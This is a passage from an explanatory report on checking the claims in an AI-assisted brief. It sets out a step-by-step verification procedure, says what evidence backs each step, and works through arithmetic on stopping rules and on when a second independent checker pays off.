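Tests on AI systems give some support for using an independent second checker. Asking Fox's best whole-note judge eight times instead of once raised its score on missing facts only from 59% to 63%. Combining the two fact-list methods helped somewhat more, flagging notes from 84 of 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the better method alone. As with pooled AI reviewers, adding a checker that works differently helps more than repeating the same one, though the combination would also produce more false alarms.

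### A procedure for the grocery brief

The analyst can combine the better-supported steps as follows. The right-hand column shows which steps have been tested on claims and which are borrowed from image reading or based only on theory.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Before reading the brief, write down how many claims to check. | Theory only |
| 2. List all 20 claims, including those tucked into subordinate clauses, and leave the verdicts blank. | Tested on AI checkers, with facts listed from the source; boxes around items helped people find faint targets in image search |
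| 3. Put the list in random order. | Theory only |
| 4. Open the source for each claim and find the passage, without reading any AI explanation first. | Tested on people checking AI answers |
| 5. Write down what the source gives before deciding. | Borrowed from image reading, where speaking aloud seemed to help |
| 6. Give every claim its own verdict: matches, contradicts or not found. | Separate verdicts tested on AI checkers; a yes or no for each target also helped in object search |
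| 7. Record any error and keep going. | Borrowed from image reading, where people searched less after a find |

At step 5, her own list shows "11%" next to "18%" for the claim about online sales. She can still explain the difference away, but she can overlook it only if she first copies the figure incorrectly. A claim marked "not found" counts as unresolved, so she has to ask for a source, reword it or delete it.

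The stopping rule in step 1 depends on the stakes. In the loan decision, a missed error takes up 590 more minutes than a caught one, so she should check all 20 claims, which takes an hour.

For an internal note, where a missed error takes up only one extra hour, she could check ten random claims and stop if all ten are accurate. If any are false, she checks the other ten as well. Suppose the brief has two fabrications and she catches 90% of those she checks. Ten random checks would catch 45% of the fabrications on average, and the extension raises that to 66%. The extension can't help when there is only one fabrication, because she would check the other ten only after catching it.

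Whether to add a second checker depends on how good the first one is. Suppose there was a 50% chance of one fabrication before the analyst checked all 20 claims and found none. If she catches 90% of false claims, there is a 9% chance that she missed one. A second check by someone equally good, whose misses are independent of hers, would take 60 minutes and save about 48 on average at the loan's stakes. If both catch only 74%, the estimate for Irons's participants with the whole article, the remaining risk is 21% and the second check saves about 90 minutes. The bank therefore needs to know its analysts' detection rate before deciding, and planting test errors is the most direct way to measure it.
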